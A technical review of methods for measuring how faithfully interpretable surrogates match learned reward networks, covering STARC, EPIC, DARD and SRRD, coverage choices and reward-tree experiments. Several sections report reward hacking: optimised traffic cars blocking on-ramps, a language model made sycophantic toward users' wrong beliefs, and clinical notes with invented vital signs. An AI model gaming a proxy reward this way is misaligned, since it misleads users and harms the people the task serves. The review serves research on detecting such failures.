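When a language model's whole response receives one score, the prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the episode ends there. VAL then reduces to subtracting the average score of the reference model's responses to a prompt from the score of each response to that prompt. A tester can estimate this average by sampling several responses per prompt from the reference model.

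### Soundness and completeness

Write V_N(π) for the expected return of policy π under the network and V_S(π) for its expected return under the surrogate. Let range_N be the difference between the best and worst returns that any policy can get under the network. A distance D is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever the surrogate rates policy π₂ at least as highly as policy π₁,

V_N(π₁) − V_N(π₂) ≤ U · range_N · D.

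The left-hand side is the loss, measured by the network's reward, when an agent follows the surrogate in moving from π₁ to π₂. Soundness means that a small distance guarantees a small loss relative to range_N. A distance is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, some such move causes a loss of at least L · range_N · D. (The definition also requires a distance of 0 between two rewards if each gives all policies the same value.) If a distance is complete, a large value means that some move based on the surrogate would cause a large loss relative to range_N.

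Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC metric is sound and complete in environments with finitely many states and actions. Their explanation is geometric. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it makes each transition, with later transitions discounted. The policy's return is the sum of each frequency times the reward for that transition, so a reward function acts as a direction in the space of these lists. The worst-case loss depends on the angle between the network's direction and the surrogate's, after both are projected onto the lists that policies can produce. STARC metrics measure this angle up to constant factors.

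The definitions cover every pair of policies, which makes them stricter than the regret used so far. Suppose a surrogate gives 1 for entering state 3, as F does, but also 0.9 for entering state 2. The best policy is still to go to state 3 and stay, so the regret is 0, but the STARC distance is 0.46. An agent that had learned to alternate between states 3 and 1 would have a true return of 4/3. Its return under the surrogate would also be 4/3, but staying in state 2 would give 1.8, so training on the surrogate could move the agent to that policy, which has a true return of 0. This is a weakness in the surrogate because training often stops before reaching the best policy.

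Some purposes need only a weaker measure. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use three other measures to judge rewards inferred from the actions of an agent that is still learning. The weakest is only the return lost by doing what is best under the inferred reward. They prove that this loss can be kept low assuming only that the learner's average regret shrinks to zero, but that the two stricter measures can't be kept low under the same assumption.

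Any two distances that are sound and complete agree up to constant factors. The worst loss, as a share of range_N, is at least L₁D₁ because the first distance is complete and at most U₂D₂ because the second is sound, so D₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)D₂. Swapping the two distances gives the reverse bound. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve on STARC substantially. That is true of the form of the guarantee, but the constants depend on the environment and can be large, so two STARC metrics can still rank a pair of surrogates differently.

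One version gives a bound on the loss with an explicit constant. It divides each canonicalised reward by its range of returns, which Skalse and colleagues prove is a valid norm for this purpose, and defines the distance D as the largest difference on any transition. The earlier argument for the largest pointwise error then shows that the relative loss is at most 2D/(1 − γ). For example, a milder surrogate that gives 1 for entering state 3 and 0.1 for entering state 2 is at distance 0.033 from N, so the loss is at most 13% of the range. The true worst case is 10%, while the tighter version of EPIC's bound allows a loss of 1.5 out of 2, or 77%. However, computing the range requires finding the best and worst policies under both rewards, which is practical only in small environments.

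### Why EPIC is not sound

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment, even though it has a regret bound. The bound has the form constant × ‖N‖₂ × D, and ‖N‖₂, the size of the network's reward, can be huge while the range of achievable returns is tiny.

The three-state environment, again with the move 3→1 impossible, illustrates this. Suppose the network gives a reward of 1 for entering state 3 and the surrogate gives −1, so that they rank all policies in opposite orders. Suppose also that both give 100 for the impossible move. No agent can collect this reward, but it dominates both canonicalised rewards. The EPIC distance is therefore 0.018, which looks like an almost perfect match. Leaving the impossible move out of the correlation raises the distance only to 0.03, because the 100 still affects the averages used in canonicalisation. The STARC distance is 1, the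 maximum on the halved scale.

EPIC's bound still holds here. As the shared value grows, D shrinks and ‖N‖₂ grows, both in proportion, so their product does not fall and the bound never guarantees a small loss. But the distance alone is badly misleading. A reward network's outputs on impossible inputs could well be extreme, and a surrogate fitted to those outputs would share them.

EPIC is not complete either. The surrogate with a distance of 0.28 and the same policy ordering as N is a counterexample.

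### How well STARC predicts regret

Skalse and colleagues generated random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and several random rewards for each. They computed the regret between 49,152 pairs of rewards and checked how well 223 measures correlated with this regret.

| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL and L2 norms | 0.856 |
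| STARC with VAL and L1 norms | 0.873 |

VAL beat EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms tested. The choice of norms also mattered. EPIC's canonicalisation had a correlation of only 0.052 in one combination that used norms based on the largest value instead of L2.

STARC's advantage is consistent but moderate. A correlation of 0.873 accounts for 76% of the variation in regret, compared with 61% for EPIC. More importantly, the rewards in each pair were random, whereas a surrogate is built to resemble the learned reward network. Correlations usually fall when the data cover a narrower range, so all of these measures will probably be worse at telling two fairly good surrogates apart.

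A second experiment used Reacher, where the states are continuous and the researchers had to estimate the distances from samples. They compared the true reward with four others, using L2 norms without halving the distances, which therefore range from 0 to 2. The last column converts each estimated distance D to the equivalent correlation, 1 − D²/2.

| Reward compared with the true reward | Expected relation | Estimated distance | Equivalent correlation |
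|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus random shaping | Equivalent (distance 0) | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Reward with a second, lesser target | Similar | 1.26 | 0.21 |
| Random linear reward | Unrelated (about 1.41) | 1.38 | 0.05 |
| Negative of the true reward | Opposite (distance 2) | 1.71 | −0.46 |

The estimated distances rank the rewards correctly, but their values are wrong. Noise in the estimates pulled every correlation towards 0, so an exactly equivalent reward seemed to share only part of its variation with the original. Skalse and colleagues say this is not a fundamental problem for ranking rewards. It is a serious problem for judging a single surrogate, however, because a distance of 0.9 could mean a perfect surrogate measured noisily or a mediocre one measured accurately.

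A tester can separate the two cases by adding random shaping to the network and measuring the distance between the original and the shaped copy. The true distance is 0, so the measured distance shows how much of the surrogate's distance could be noise. If the shaped copy is at a distance of 0.90 and the surrogate is at 0.95, there is little evidence that the surrogate differs from the network. The distance between the network and its negative gives the upper end of the usable scale.

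A simulator lets the tester remove most of this noise. Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate W, but the networks trained for the two rewards will have different errors. The tester can instead run the reference policy several times from both s and s′, and score the same runs with both the learned reward and the surrogate. Shaping then cancels even with few runs, as it does with the shared batch in EPIC, provided the runs are long. Two equivalent rewards therefore get a distance near 0.

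### When most transitions are missing

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* considers a tester who has a record of transitions and their rewards but cannot look up the reward of any other. In a 10 × 10 grid where an agent moves one square at a time, fewer than 400 of at least 10,000 conceivable transitions can appear in the record. EPIC's averages are then missing many transitions, so the shaping no longer cancels.

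The paper shows this in an example with eight states, where every reward is 1 plus random shaping. Shaping should not change a transition's canonicalised reward. Over 1,000 random shapings, the standard deviation of EPIC's canonicalised reward for one transition was 0 with a complete record, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

The proposed remedy is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It averages over moves in the record, like DARD, but adds terms to cancel the shaping that this leaves behind:

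C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)
+ γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)].

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ those that follow s, except final states. S₃ contains every state from which a recorded transition starts, and S₄ the states that follow those. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow S₁ and S₂, respectively. The first line alone would leave the potentials of S₁ through S₄, and each term on the second line cancels one of them. The second line also introduces potentials of S₅ and S₆, which cancel in pairs. Only the last two terms use transitions that may not exist, and the record will usually contain at least some of the transitions used in those terms.

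The paper proves an upper limit on the "relative shaping error" of each method. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the limits are M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD. SRRD's lower limit is weaker evidence in its favor than it appears, because the leftover shaping has the same worst-case limit, 2M, for all three methods. The proof then divides by Z times the number of terms that remain in the formula, and SRRD's limit is lowest because its formula is longest. SRRD's regret bound is 32K‖R‖₂D/(1 − γ), twice EPIC's, and is open to the same objection about scale.

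The experiments are more persuasive. They used 20 × 20 versions of a grid world and Bouncing Balls to compare samples from a reward with samples from a shaped version of it, for which the correct distance is 0. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC performed only slightly better than a plain correlation.

The researchers also used the distances to classify agents by their reward functions. They assigned each unlabelled reward to the most common agent among its nearest labelled rewards. The test covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward in each. Across the 28 cases, average accuracy was 74% with SRRD, 70% with both EPIC and DARD, and 67% with plain correlation. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 cases and better than DARD in 24. Its lead was clearest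 for hand-written rewards, but the researchers had added shaping to some of these themselves.

The paper also adds random noise to one of the two rewards in the grid world. With noise of up to five times the largest reward, every method gave results close to plain correlation. Noise that large changes which policies are best, so a large distance is correct, though the paper treats these results as a failure.

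The problem SRRD solves rarely arises in fidelity tests, because the tester can usually query both the network and the surrogate on any transition. SRRD becomes relevant when the network is no longer available and only its logged scores remain.

### Which distance to use

If the dynamics will stay the same and a simulator is available, STARC with VAL is the best choice. It has the strongest guarantee and the best record of predicting regret, and shared runs reduce noise. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* leaves STARC out of its experiments because estimating W takes much more computation than sampling. That computation is modest for a fidelity test, since the same runs can be used for every surrogate and no policy has to be trained.

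If the dynamics are fixed and the tester has only logged transitions but can still query the network, there are two options. If the surrogate is a formula or a tree with small leaves, the tester can fit a model of the environment to the logs and use DARD. The other option is VAL, with the policy that produced the logs as the reference policy. VAL requires fitting W across many trajectories. The logged return from each state can't be used as W, because a step's reward plus the discounted return from the next state always equals the return from the current state, which would make every canonicalised reward 0. With either method, the tester should also report the distance between the network and a shaped copy of it. If the tester has only logged scores and can't query the network, SRRD is the natural choice, though it is safer for ranking surrogates than for certifying one.

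If the dynamics may change, a small STARC or DARD distance in the present environment guarantees little. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies rewards inferred from behaviour, but its proofs use a fact about rewards in general: two rewards can be equivalent under one set of dynamics and far apart under another, however similar the dynamics are. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability, and a surrogate gives 1,000 for X and −1,000 for Y where the network gives 0 for both. The surrogate and the network both give the action an expected reward of 0, so they are equivalent. If the probability of X rises to 51%, the surrogate's expected reward for the action becomes 20, while the network's is still 0. The same can happen with a small change in the discount factor, because shaping designed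 for one discount factor does not cancel under another.

A surrogate like that would have enormous errors on individual transitions, so a pointwise check would catch it. If the new environments are known in advance, the tester can compute STARC separately in each. Otherwise, EPIC is the better main score because it does not assume the current environment's dynamics. The tester should then check that extreme outputs on a few implausible transitions do not dominate the correlation.

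## Choosing the states and transitions to measure over

Every score described so far is an average over a coverage distribution, which sets how much weight each transition gets. Changing the weights can change the same surrogate's score from the worst possible to perfect.

Tree P shows this clearly because it has only one error. It gives the move 3→3 a reward of −4, while the network N gives −1, so its mean squared error is 9w, where w is that move's share of the weight. In the table, all rollouts start in state 1, and each step counts half as much as the one before to match the discount factor of 0.5. EPIC's canonicalisation weights the three states equally in every row.

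| Coverage distribution | Weight on 3→3 | Squared error of P | EPIC distance of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine moves equally | 1/9 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Random policy | 1/18 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| N's optimal policy | 1/2 | 4.5 | undefined |
| Half random, half N's optimal | 5/18 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| P's optimal policy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Moves out of states 1 and 2 only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

P's regret is 2/3 throughout, a third of the best return.

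N's optimal policy goes to state 3 and stays there, which puts half the weight on the wrong value. The EPIC distance is undefined for these rollouts because canonicalised N gives 2/3 to both moves the policy makes, and correlation is undefined when one variable is constant. P's optimal policy never makes the move 3→3, since P undervalues it, so squared error on its rollouts is 0. The error still affects the EPIC distance through the averages used in canonicalisation, but the distance of 1 means little because the policy makes only two kinds of move, into state 3 and out of it, and two points always lie on a straight line.

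Neither score shows the problem if the test excludes moves out of state 3. The canonicalisation still uses the wrong value, but this only halves P's canonicalised rewards on the six remaining moves, and halving them all doesn't change the correlation.

Changing the weights can also reverse which of two surrogates has the lower error. With equal weights, P has a squared error of 1, compared with 1.56 for tree T. When the errors are weighted by the visits of N's optimal policy, T has the lower error, 2.78 compared with 4.5, although its regret is three times as large as P's.

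### What each distribution covers

Held-out examples from the network's training data are an obvious place to start. The network's outputs there rest on human judgements, so a good score shows that the surrogate reproduces what people taught the network. But training an agent on either the network's reward or the surrogate's moves it away from these examples. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this mismatch for language models. The data may also lack whole regions of the state space. In the CartPole comparisons, for example, the cart almost never left the track.

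Rollouts of a random policy need no training and reach many states near the start, but they rarely reach the later stages of a task that takes a long run of correct choices. If a goal requires 20 correct moves in a row with four options each time, about one random attempt in a trillion succeeds. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* distinguishes two reasons a sample may lack transitions: too few rollouts, and limits on how the agent can move. More rollouts help with the first but can't add transitions that the agent is unable to make.

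Expert rollouts put most of the weight on transitions that a good agent repeats, which makes them very good at exposing P's error. But they contain few mistakes and few alternatives. If the surrogate gives a huge reward somewhere off the expert's path, an expert rollout will not show it.

Uniform sampling, or drawing each coordinate of a state separately from some range, leaves no region out, but in a task with many coordinates, most of the resulting states are impossible. The equivalent for a language model is a random string of tokens, which is almost always gibberish.

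The most directly relevant rollouts come from policies trained on the two rewards. As the regret derivation for single-transition errors showed, an underestimate by the surrogate does harm only on transitions that the network's best policy uses, and an overestimate only on those that the surrogate's best policy uses. A tester therefore needs rollouts from both policies. P's error is an underestimate, so it appears only in the rollouts of the network's policy. However, the tester has to train two policies, and the rollouts depend on the training algorithm, the starting states and the dynamics. Once both policies exist, the tester can also measure the regret by comparing their returns under the network, and the rollouts then mainly help to locate the transitions responsible.

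### PointMaze and the Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues tested how much the coverage distribution matters in PointMaze, where an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They measured distances from the true reward on rollouts of a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that had a 5% chance at each step of switching between the two. The states and actions used in canonicalisation came from the same rollouts, so they also changed with the policy.

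Four of the rewards were learned. The researchers trained one by regression on the true reward's values, much as people distil a surrogate, and another on preference comparisons. The other two came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which infers a reward from expert demonstrations while training a policy to imitate the expert. One AIRL reward depended only on states, and the other on states and actions.

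They designed a sixth reward, Mirage, to make the metrics misleading. It matches the true reward except near a "mirage" state on the far side of the wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Each group of three distances in the table covers random, expert and mixed rollouts, in that order. The returns are for policies trained on each reward, first in the original maze and then in one with the wall moved.

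| Reward | EPIC | NPEC | Episode Return Correlation | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | <0.001, <0.001, <0.001 | <0.001, 0.003, <0.001 | 0, 0, 0 | −5.2, −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.036, 0.034, 0.026 | 0.001, 0.039, <0.001 | 0.010, 0.091, 0.002 | −5.5, −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.069, 0.100, 0.057 | 0.009, 1.333, 0.010 | 0.025, 0.360, 0.020 | −5.6, −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572, 0.520, 0.404 | 0.817, 2.706, 0.488 | 0.549, 0.523, 0.240 | −27.3, −22.7 |
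| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776, 0.930, 0.894 | 1.067, 2.040, 1.039 | 0.803, 0.722, 0.964 | −30.7, −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017, <0.001, 0.397 | 0.001, 0.006, 0.597 | 0.035, <0.001, 0.166 | −30.4, −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, EPIC was the metric least sensitive to the choice of transitions. None of its distances varied by as much as a factor of two, and the order of the rewards never changed. By EPIC, the states-only AIRL reward was about 8 times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was on random rollouts, and 5 times as far on expert rollouts. The same ratio fell from 22 to 1.5 with Episode Return Correlation, and from 96 to 2 with NPEC. NPEC also reversed the order of the two AIRL rewards on expert rollouts.

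All three metrics gave Mirage misleadingly low distances from the true reward. On random rollouts its EPIC distance was 0.017, half that of the best learned reward, yet policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst learned reward. The 95% interval for the 0.017 estimate runs from 0.003 to 0.035, probably because the estimate depends on a few chance visits to the mirage. On expert rollouts the distance was almost exactly 0.

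The mixture exposed Mirage, with an EPIC distance of 0.397, because expert behaviour took the agent around the wall and random behaviour then took it off the expert's path. Switching in the middle of an episode was essential, because pooling complete random rollouts with complete expert ones would have produced very few visits to the mirage, where neither policy tends to go. The mixture's success also depended partly on where the mirage was.

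This result applies to surrogates more directly than most results in this literature. Gleave and colleagues made Mirage by editing one region of the reference reward, so it differs from the reference the same way P differs from N.

They also tried four deliberately bad distributions. The EPIC distance of the regression reward, which trains nearly expert policies, rose to 0.13 when states and next states were paired at random, 0.40 when every coordinate was drawn independently from a normal distribution, 0.71 when the agent was confined to a tiny square away from the goal, and 0.21 when the policy headed for the wrong corner. Mirage scored 0.04 on the first distribution and less than 0.001 on the other three. Bad coverage can therefore make a good reward look poor as well as hide a fault. According to the paper's text, EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changed under only one of these distributions,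 but its table shows changes under two, the tiny square and the wrong corner.

### How optimisation breaks a correlation

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds the same problem into its definition of reward hacking. It defines a correlated proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if optimising it yields less true reward than the base policy earned.

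By this definition, T is a hackable proxy for N. Over the visits of a random policy that starts in state 1, T's correlation with N is 0.77. The random policy earns an unshaped return of 2/3, whereas an agent that optimises T stays in state 1 and earns 0. Optimising P earns 4/3, so P is not hackable, even though it has regret, because the definition compares this return with the base policy's, not the best policy's.

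Laidlaw and colleagues found this pattern in five environments. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under a sensible base policy, but optimising it lowered the true reward.

| Environment | True reward of base policy | After optimising the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2,280 | −57,380 |
| Pandemic response | −12.3 | −29.6 |
| Insulin dosing | −72,600 | −599,000 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.2 |
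| Tomato-watering grid | 5.9 | 2.4 |

In the traffic task, the proxy was average speed. Human drivers who go faster usually have shorter journeys, but the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely. The language-model test is the closest to a fidelity test, because the "true" reward was a large reward model and the proxy was a smaller one.

They also prove how far a correlation can be trusted away from the base policy. The theorem concerns a proxy and a true reward, but its proof applies to any two rewards, so the network N can take the place of the true reward and a surrogate S that of the proxy. Let r be their correlation over the base policy's visits. For a new policy, let ΔN and ΔS be the gains in average discounted reward per step over the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. Then

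ΔN ≥ (1/r) · [ΔS − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the ratio of the new policy's frequency for each transition to the base policy's, minus 1. With r = 0.99, √((1 − r²)χ²) is 0.24 standard deviations when χ² is 3 and 1.4 when χ² is 100. A high correlation therefore means much less once the policy has moved far.

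P and N have a correlation of 0.95 over the random policy's visits. The optimal policy for P has a χ² divergence of 3 from those visits and gains 0.23 standard deviations under P. The theorem guarantees only that the change under N is no worse than −0.32 standard deviations, and the actual change is +0.17.

The theorem does not cover policies that make transitions the base policy never makes. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out that a correlation does not constrain the reward on those transitions, so in the worst case the reward can be arbitrarily bad.

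### Broad or narrow coverage

The case for broad coverage is that both the agent and the environment may change. Suppose the network ranks outcome A above B and B above C, while the surrogate ranks A above C and C above B. Every good rollout ends in A, so testing on good rollouts doesn't reveal the disagreement. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent optimizing the surrogate will choose C, the outcome the network ranks lowest. Gleave and colleagues give this example with a user in place of the network and a learned reward in place of the surrogate. They also describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff that have the same optimal policy if every move succeeds but different ones if the agent can slip. With broad coverage, the EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27.

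The argument for narrow coverage is that a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs may be arbitrary and not worth matching, which is the concern behind DARD. The regression reward's distance of 0.40 on independently drawn coordinates shows that this effect can be large.

The argument for measuring over a narrow set of transitions is weaker for fidelity than for judging a learned reward against human wishes. If the network gives a very high reward to a strange but reachable state, an agent trained on it may go there even if that reward is meaningless, and a faithful surrogate should show this. The measurement should therefore cover transitions an agent could reach, including unfamiliar ones, and exclude those it couldn't. Gleave and colleagues similarly recommend broad coverage of plausible transitions and warn against putting weight on impossible ones.

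No single weighting works well for transitions that are reachable but rare, because a low weight hides their errors and a high weight lets them dominate the score. It is better to report the error on several distributions separately. P has an error of 0.5 on random rollouts, 4.5 on rollouts of the network's best policy and 0 on rollouts of P's own best policy. These separate figures show where P goes wrong, which a pooled figure would hide.

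### Reweighting an existing sample

A tester with a sample from one policy can estimate the score under another by weighting each transition by its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency under the old one. For example, the move 3→3 has frequency 1/18 under the random policy and 1/2 under N's optimal policy, so each such move in a sample from the random policy gets a weight of 9. This raises the estimated squared error of P from 0.5 to 4.5, the correct value under N's optimal policy.

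Reweighting a sample reduces its effective size to the actual size divided by 1 + χ², where χ² is the same divergence as in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem. Here χ² is 4.6, so 1,000 random transitions are about as informative as 180 from N's optimal policy. Reweighting cannot recover moves that the old policy never made.

In large environments the frequencies are unknown. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell one policy's transitions from another's, and its output approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' frequencies. They used this to keep an agent close to its base policy, but a tester could use the same ratio as a weight.

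For language models, the ratio has a simple form. Developers usually maximise reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the reference model times exp(βR), where R is the reward and β increases as the penalty weakens. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* therefore treats the problem as prediction under exponential weights. A tester can sample responses from the reference model and weight each error by exp(βN) to look for harmful underestimates, then by exp(βS) to look for harmful overestimates.

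This works only for mild optimisation. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is exp(−β²σ²) times the actual sample size. That ratio is 37% when βσ is 1, 1.8% when it is 2 and 0.012% when it is 3. In the last case, 100,000 responses give an effective sample size of about 12.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses such weights to retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Retraining only once every few policy updates was enough to clearly outperform baseline methods in summarisation and chatbot tasks. The same procedure could refit a surrogate, but it requires the probability the original model assigned to each response, which the tester may not have if the data came from several models.

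### Sampling where errors are likely

Since the network can label any input, the tester can also choose new inputs. The tree-building method of Bastani and colleagues draws new inputs for each leaf before splitting it. It first fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training inputs, with the features independent within each component. To sample inputs for a leaf, the algorithm calculates how much of each component lies inside the leaf's box, picks a component in proportion to that amount, and draws each feature from the range the box allows. An older method draws inputs from the whole distribution and discards those outside the box, so it produces very few inputs for deep leaves.

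The newer method also gave more stable trees. When Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from the same model of diabetes risk, two trees had the same test at 52% of their corresponding nodes, compared with 22% for the older method. With ten times as many samples, the figures were 67% and 25%. Stability matters because readers can learn little about the network from a rule that disappears when the sampling is repeated.

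For reward surrogates, drawing all the features of a transition this way would produce many impossible pairs of states. If a simulator is available, the tester can draw only the state and action and use the simulator to generate the next state.

In Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, the aim is to find rare outputs that a cheap reward overrates. Their "surrogate" is a language model acting as a judge, and the reference is an expensive true reward such as expert review. They prove that the regret of optimising a corrected judge is at most

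(β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error.

The variance is taken over the outputs sampled for labelling. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under the models that training might produce and its probability under the sampling distribution. Like K in EPIC's bound, it grows when testing neglects something that an optimised policy does often. (Their regret includes the penalty for leaving the reference model.)

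The researchers use the term "envelope" for the sampling distribution that minimises the worst-case factor. For each output, it takes the highest probability that the trained model would give that output under any plausible reward, then rescales these values to sum to 1. In practice, the tester draws outputs from a model already optimised for the judge and keeps the rarer ones more often. The method assumes that both the true and the corrected reward lie within a certain distance of the judge, which the researchers admit is usually impossible to verify.

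One experiment used a model that answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong belief. The model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions, but its judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimising for the judge raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after the researchers corrected the judge with 256 labels on ordinary samples, but fell to 2.1% when they used the same number of labels on envelope samples. Collecting labels for all 116 possible answers took about 450 envelope draws but more than 14,000 ordinary ones.

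In another experiment, the judge gave high scores to clinical notes with invented vital signs. The researchers used eight labelled notes to revise the judge, then trained a model against the revised judge. With ordinary samples, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. With envelope samples, 1.0% did, slightly below the untrained model's 1.6%. The labels came from a stronger language model, not from doctors.

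When the reference is a reward network, labels take little compute, so a tester could easily collect 14,000 of them. Needing fewer labels would matter for rarer faults. In a simplified model with K overrated outputs that together have probability ε, Dandapanthula and colleagues show that ordinary sampling needs about 1/ε times as many labels as envelope sampling. If ε is one in a million, ordinary sampling is impractical even with a fast network.

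### Adding the states that new policies reach

Researchers who distil policies have long dealt with the fact that a student makes mistakes, reaches states its teacher never visited, and then makes more. Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common remedy. Each round collects data with a mixture of teacher and student,

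πᵢ = βπ* + (1 − β)π̃,

where π* is the teacher, π̃ is the student and β (here a mixing weight) falls from round to round. The aim is a low average loss on the states that the student itself reaches.

A similar loop for rewards would fit a surrogate, train a policy on it, and use the network to label the transitions in that policy's rollouts. It would then add those transitions to the data, and refit and rescore the surrogate. This should catch overestimates quickly. For example, an agent that optimises T repeats the move 1→1, for which T gives 4/3 and N gives 0, so the error appears in the first round.

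The loop can miss underestimates indefinitely. If P's training data has no 3→3 move, a policy trained on P will not make one, because P scores that move too low. Each round should therefore add rollouts from a policy trained on the network. This policy has to be trained only once. Random actions partway through these rollouts would widen the coverage, as they did in PointMaze. The tester should draw new rollouts for the final score, since a surrogate will score well on transitions used to repair it.

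### Searching for the largest disagreement

Instead of waiting for a policy to find a fault, the tester can search for one. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did something similar when training reward models. They generated imaginary trajectories for a user to label by maximising

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) is how useful a label for trajectory τ would be and p(τ) is how likely the trajectory is under a learned model of the environment. They used four versions of J, which looked for trajectories with a high predicted reward, a low predicted reward, disagreement among several reward models, or little resemblance to earlier data.

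In a navigation task, the agent started near the goal during training but near a trap during testing. Reward models trained on real rollouts detected none of the unsafe states, and agents that used them failed 75% of the time. A reward model trained on imaginary trajectories detected every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. The users in these experiments were simulated.

The weight λ sets how realistic the trajectories must be, and therefore how broad the coverage is. The best setting was no restriction for navigation, a moderate one for recognising handwritten digits, and a strict one for a car-racing game. The navigation result is weak evidence for unrestricted search because Reddy and colleagues designed the task to favour it. In car racing, the training and test states were similar, and a person would have found strange images hard to label. A reward network, unlike a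 person, can score any image, though the score may be arbitrary.

The search is easier in a fidelity test because the tester can directly maximise the disagreement between the network and the surrogate. If the surrogate is a tree, the tester can search one leaf at a time. Each leaf's value is constant, so the tree underestimates the network most where the network's output is highest within the leaf's box, and overestimates it most where that output is lowest. The network's gradients can guide both searches.

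Searching for disagreements in raw outputs would often find only differences caused by shaping. F's largest raw disagreement with N, for example, is 4, on the move 3→1, and is entirely due to shaping. The tester should instead compare canonicalised rewards, or search for two trajectories with the same start and end states that the network and the surrogate rank in opposite orders.

Any disagreement found this way should be checked in the simulator to see whether an agent could encounter it. It should be left out of the average scores because the search targets extreme cases. A search that finds no large disagreement is only weak evidence that the surrogate is faithful, since gradient methods can get stuck before they reach the worst case.

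## What experiments with reward trees show about the scores

Researchers have rarely scored the same reward tree in several ways and then trained agents on it to see which score best predicted the agents' performance. *Reward Learning with Trees*, by Bewley and colleagues, is the fullest attempt. It reports preference errors, correlations between single rewards, rank correlations between returns, and the performance of the trained agents. Kalra and Brown made a smaller set of measurements on trees with soft splits.

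Both groups learned their trees from preferences between trajectories, rather than distilling them from a reward network, then compared the trees or their agents with the known reward function behind those preferences. Using a known reward function is unrealistic as a test of learning from people, and Bewley, in *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, lists thorough user evaluations among the work still to be done. The setup is closer to a fidelity test, because a reward network is also a fixed function with consistent outputs. The main difference is that a distilled tree learns from the network's value for every transition, while these trees learned only from which of two trajectories was better.

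### Three flying tasks

In each of Bewley and colleagues' tasks, an agent flies a simulated jet for up to 20 or 25 steps, each lasting about a second. In Follow, it turns to fly in formation with another jet on a straight path. In Chase, it keeps an erratically turning jet in view without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, it approaches a runway.

The known rewards, which the researchers call oracles, become more complicated from task to task. The one for Follow is linear:

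reward = −(distance + 0.05 × closing speed + 10 × tilt error),

where the tilt error is the angle between the two jets' upward axes. Chase has four terms, including a penalty of 100 for flying too low, and Land has 15. The trees could split on any of 30 features, so they also had to discover which features mattered.

The tree and the agent learned together. After each flight, the oracle compared the new trajectory with a few earlier ones chosen at random, and the algorithm rebuilt the tree from all the comparisons so far. A run ended after 200 trajectories and 1,000 comparisons, about 5% of the 19,900 possible pairs. The researchers did 10 runs for each combination of task and reward model type, and the final trees had about 20 leaves.

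### Two ways to grow a tree

The algorithm builds a tree in four stages:

1. It estimates a return for each trajectory by finding the numbers that best explain the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model.
2. It divides each trajectory's estimated return equally among its steps. A leaf's reward is the average share of the steps that fall in it.
3. It adds splits one at a time, recalculating the leaf rewards as it goes.
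4. It prunes the tree by merging leaves, looking for the best balance between few wrong predictions and few leaves.

Suppose a leaf contains three steps from a 20-step trajectory with an estimated return of 20, and one step from a trajectory with an estimated return of 0. Each of the first three steps has a 1/20 share of its trajectory's return, which is 1, and the fourth has a share of 0. The leaf's reward is the average of these shares, 0.75.

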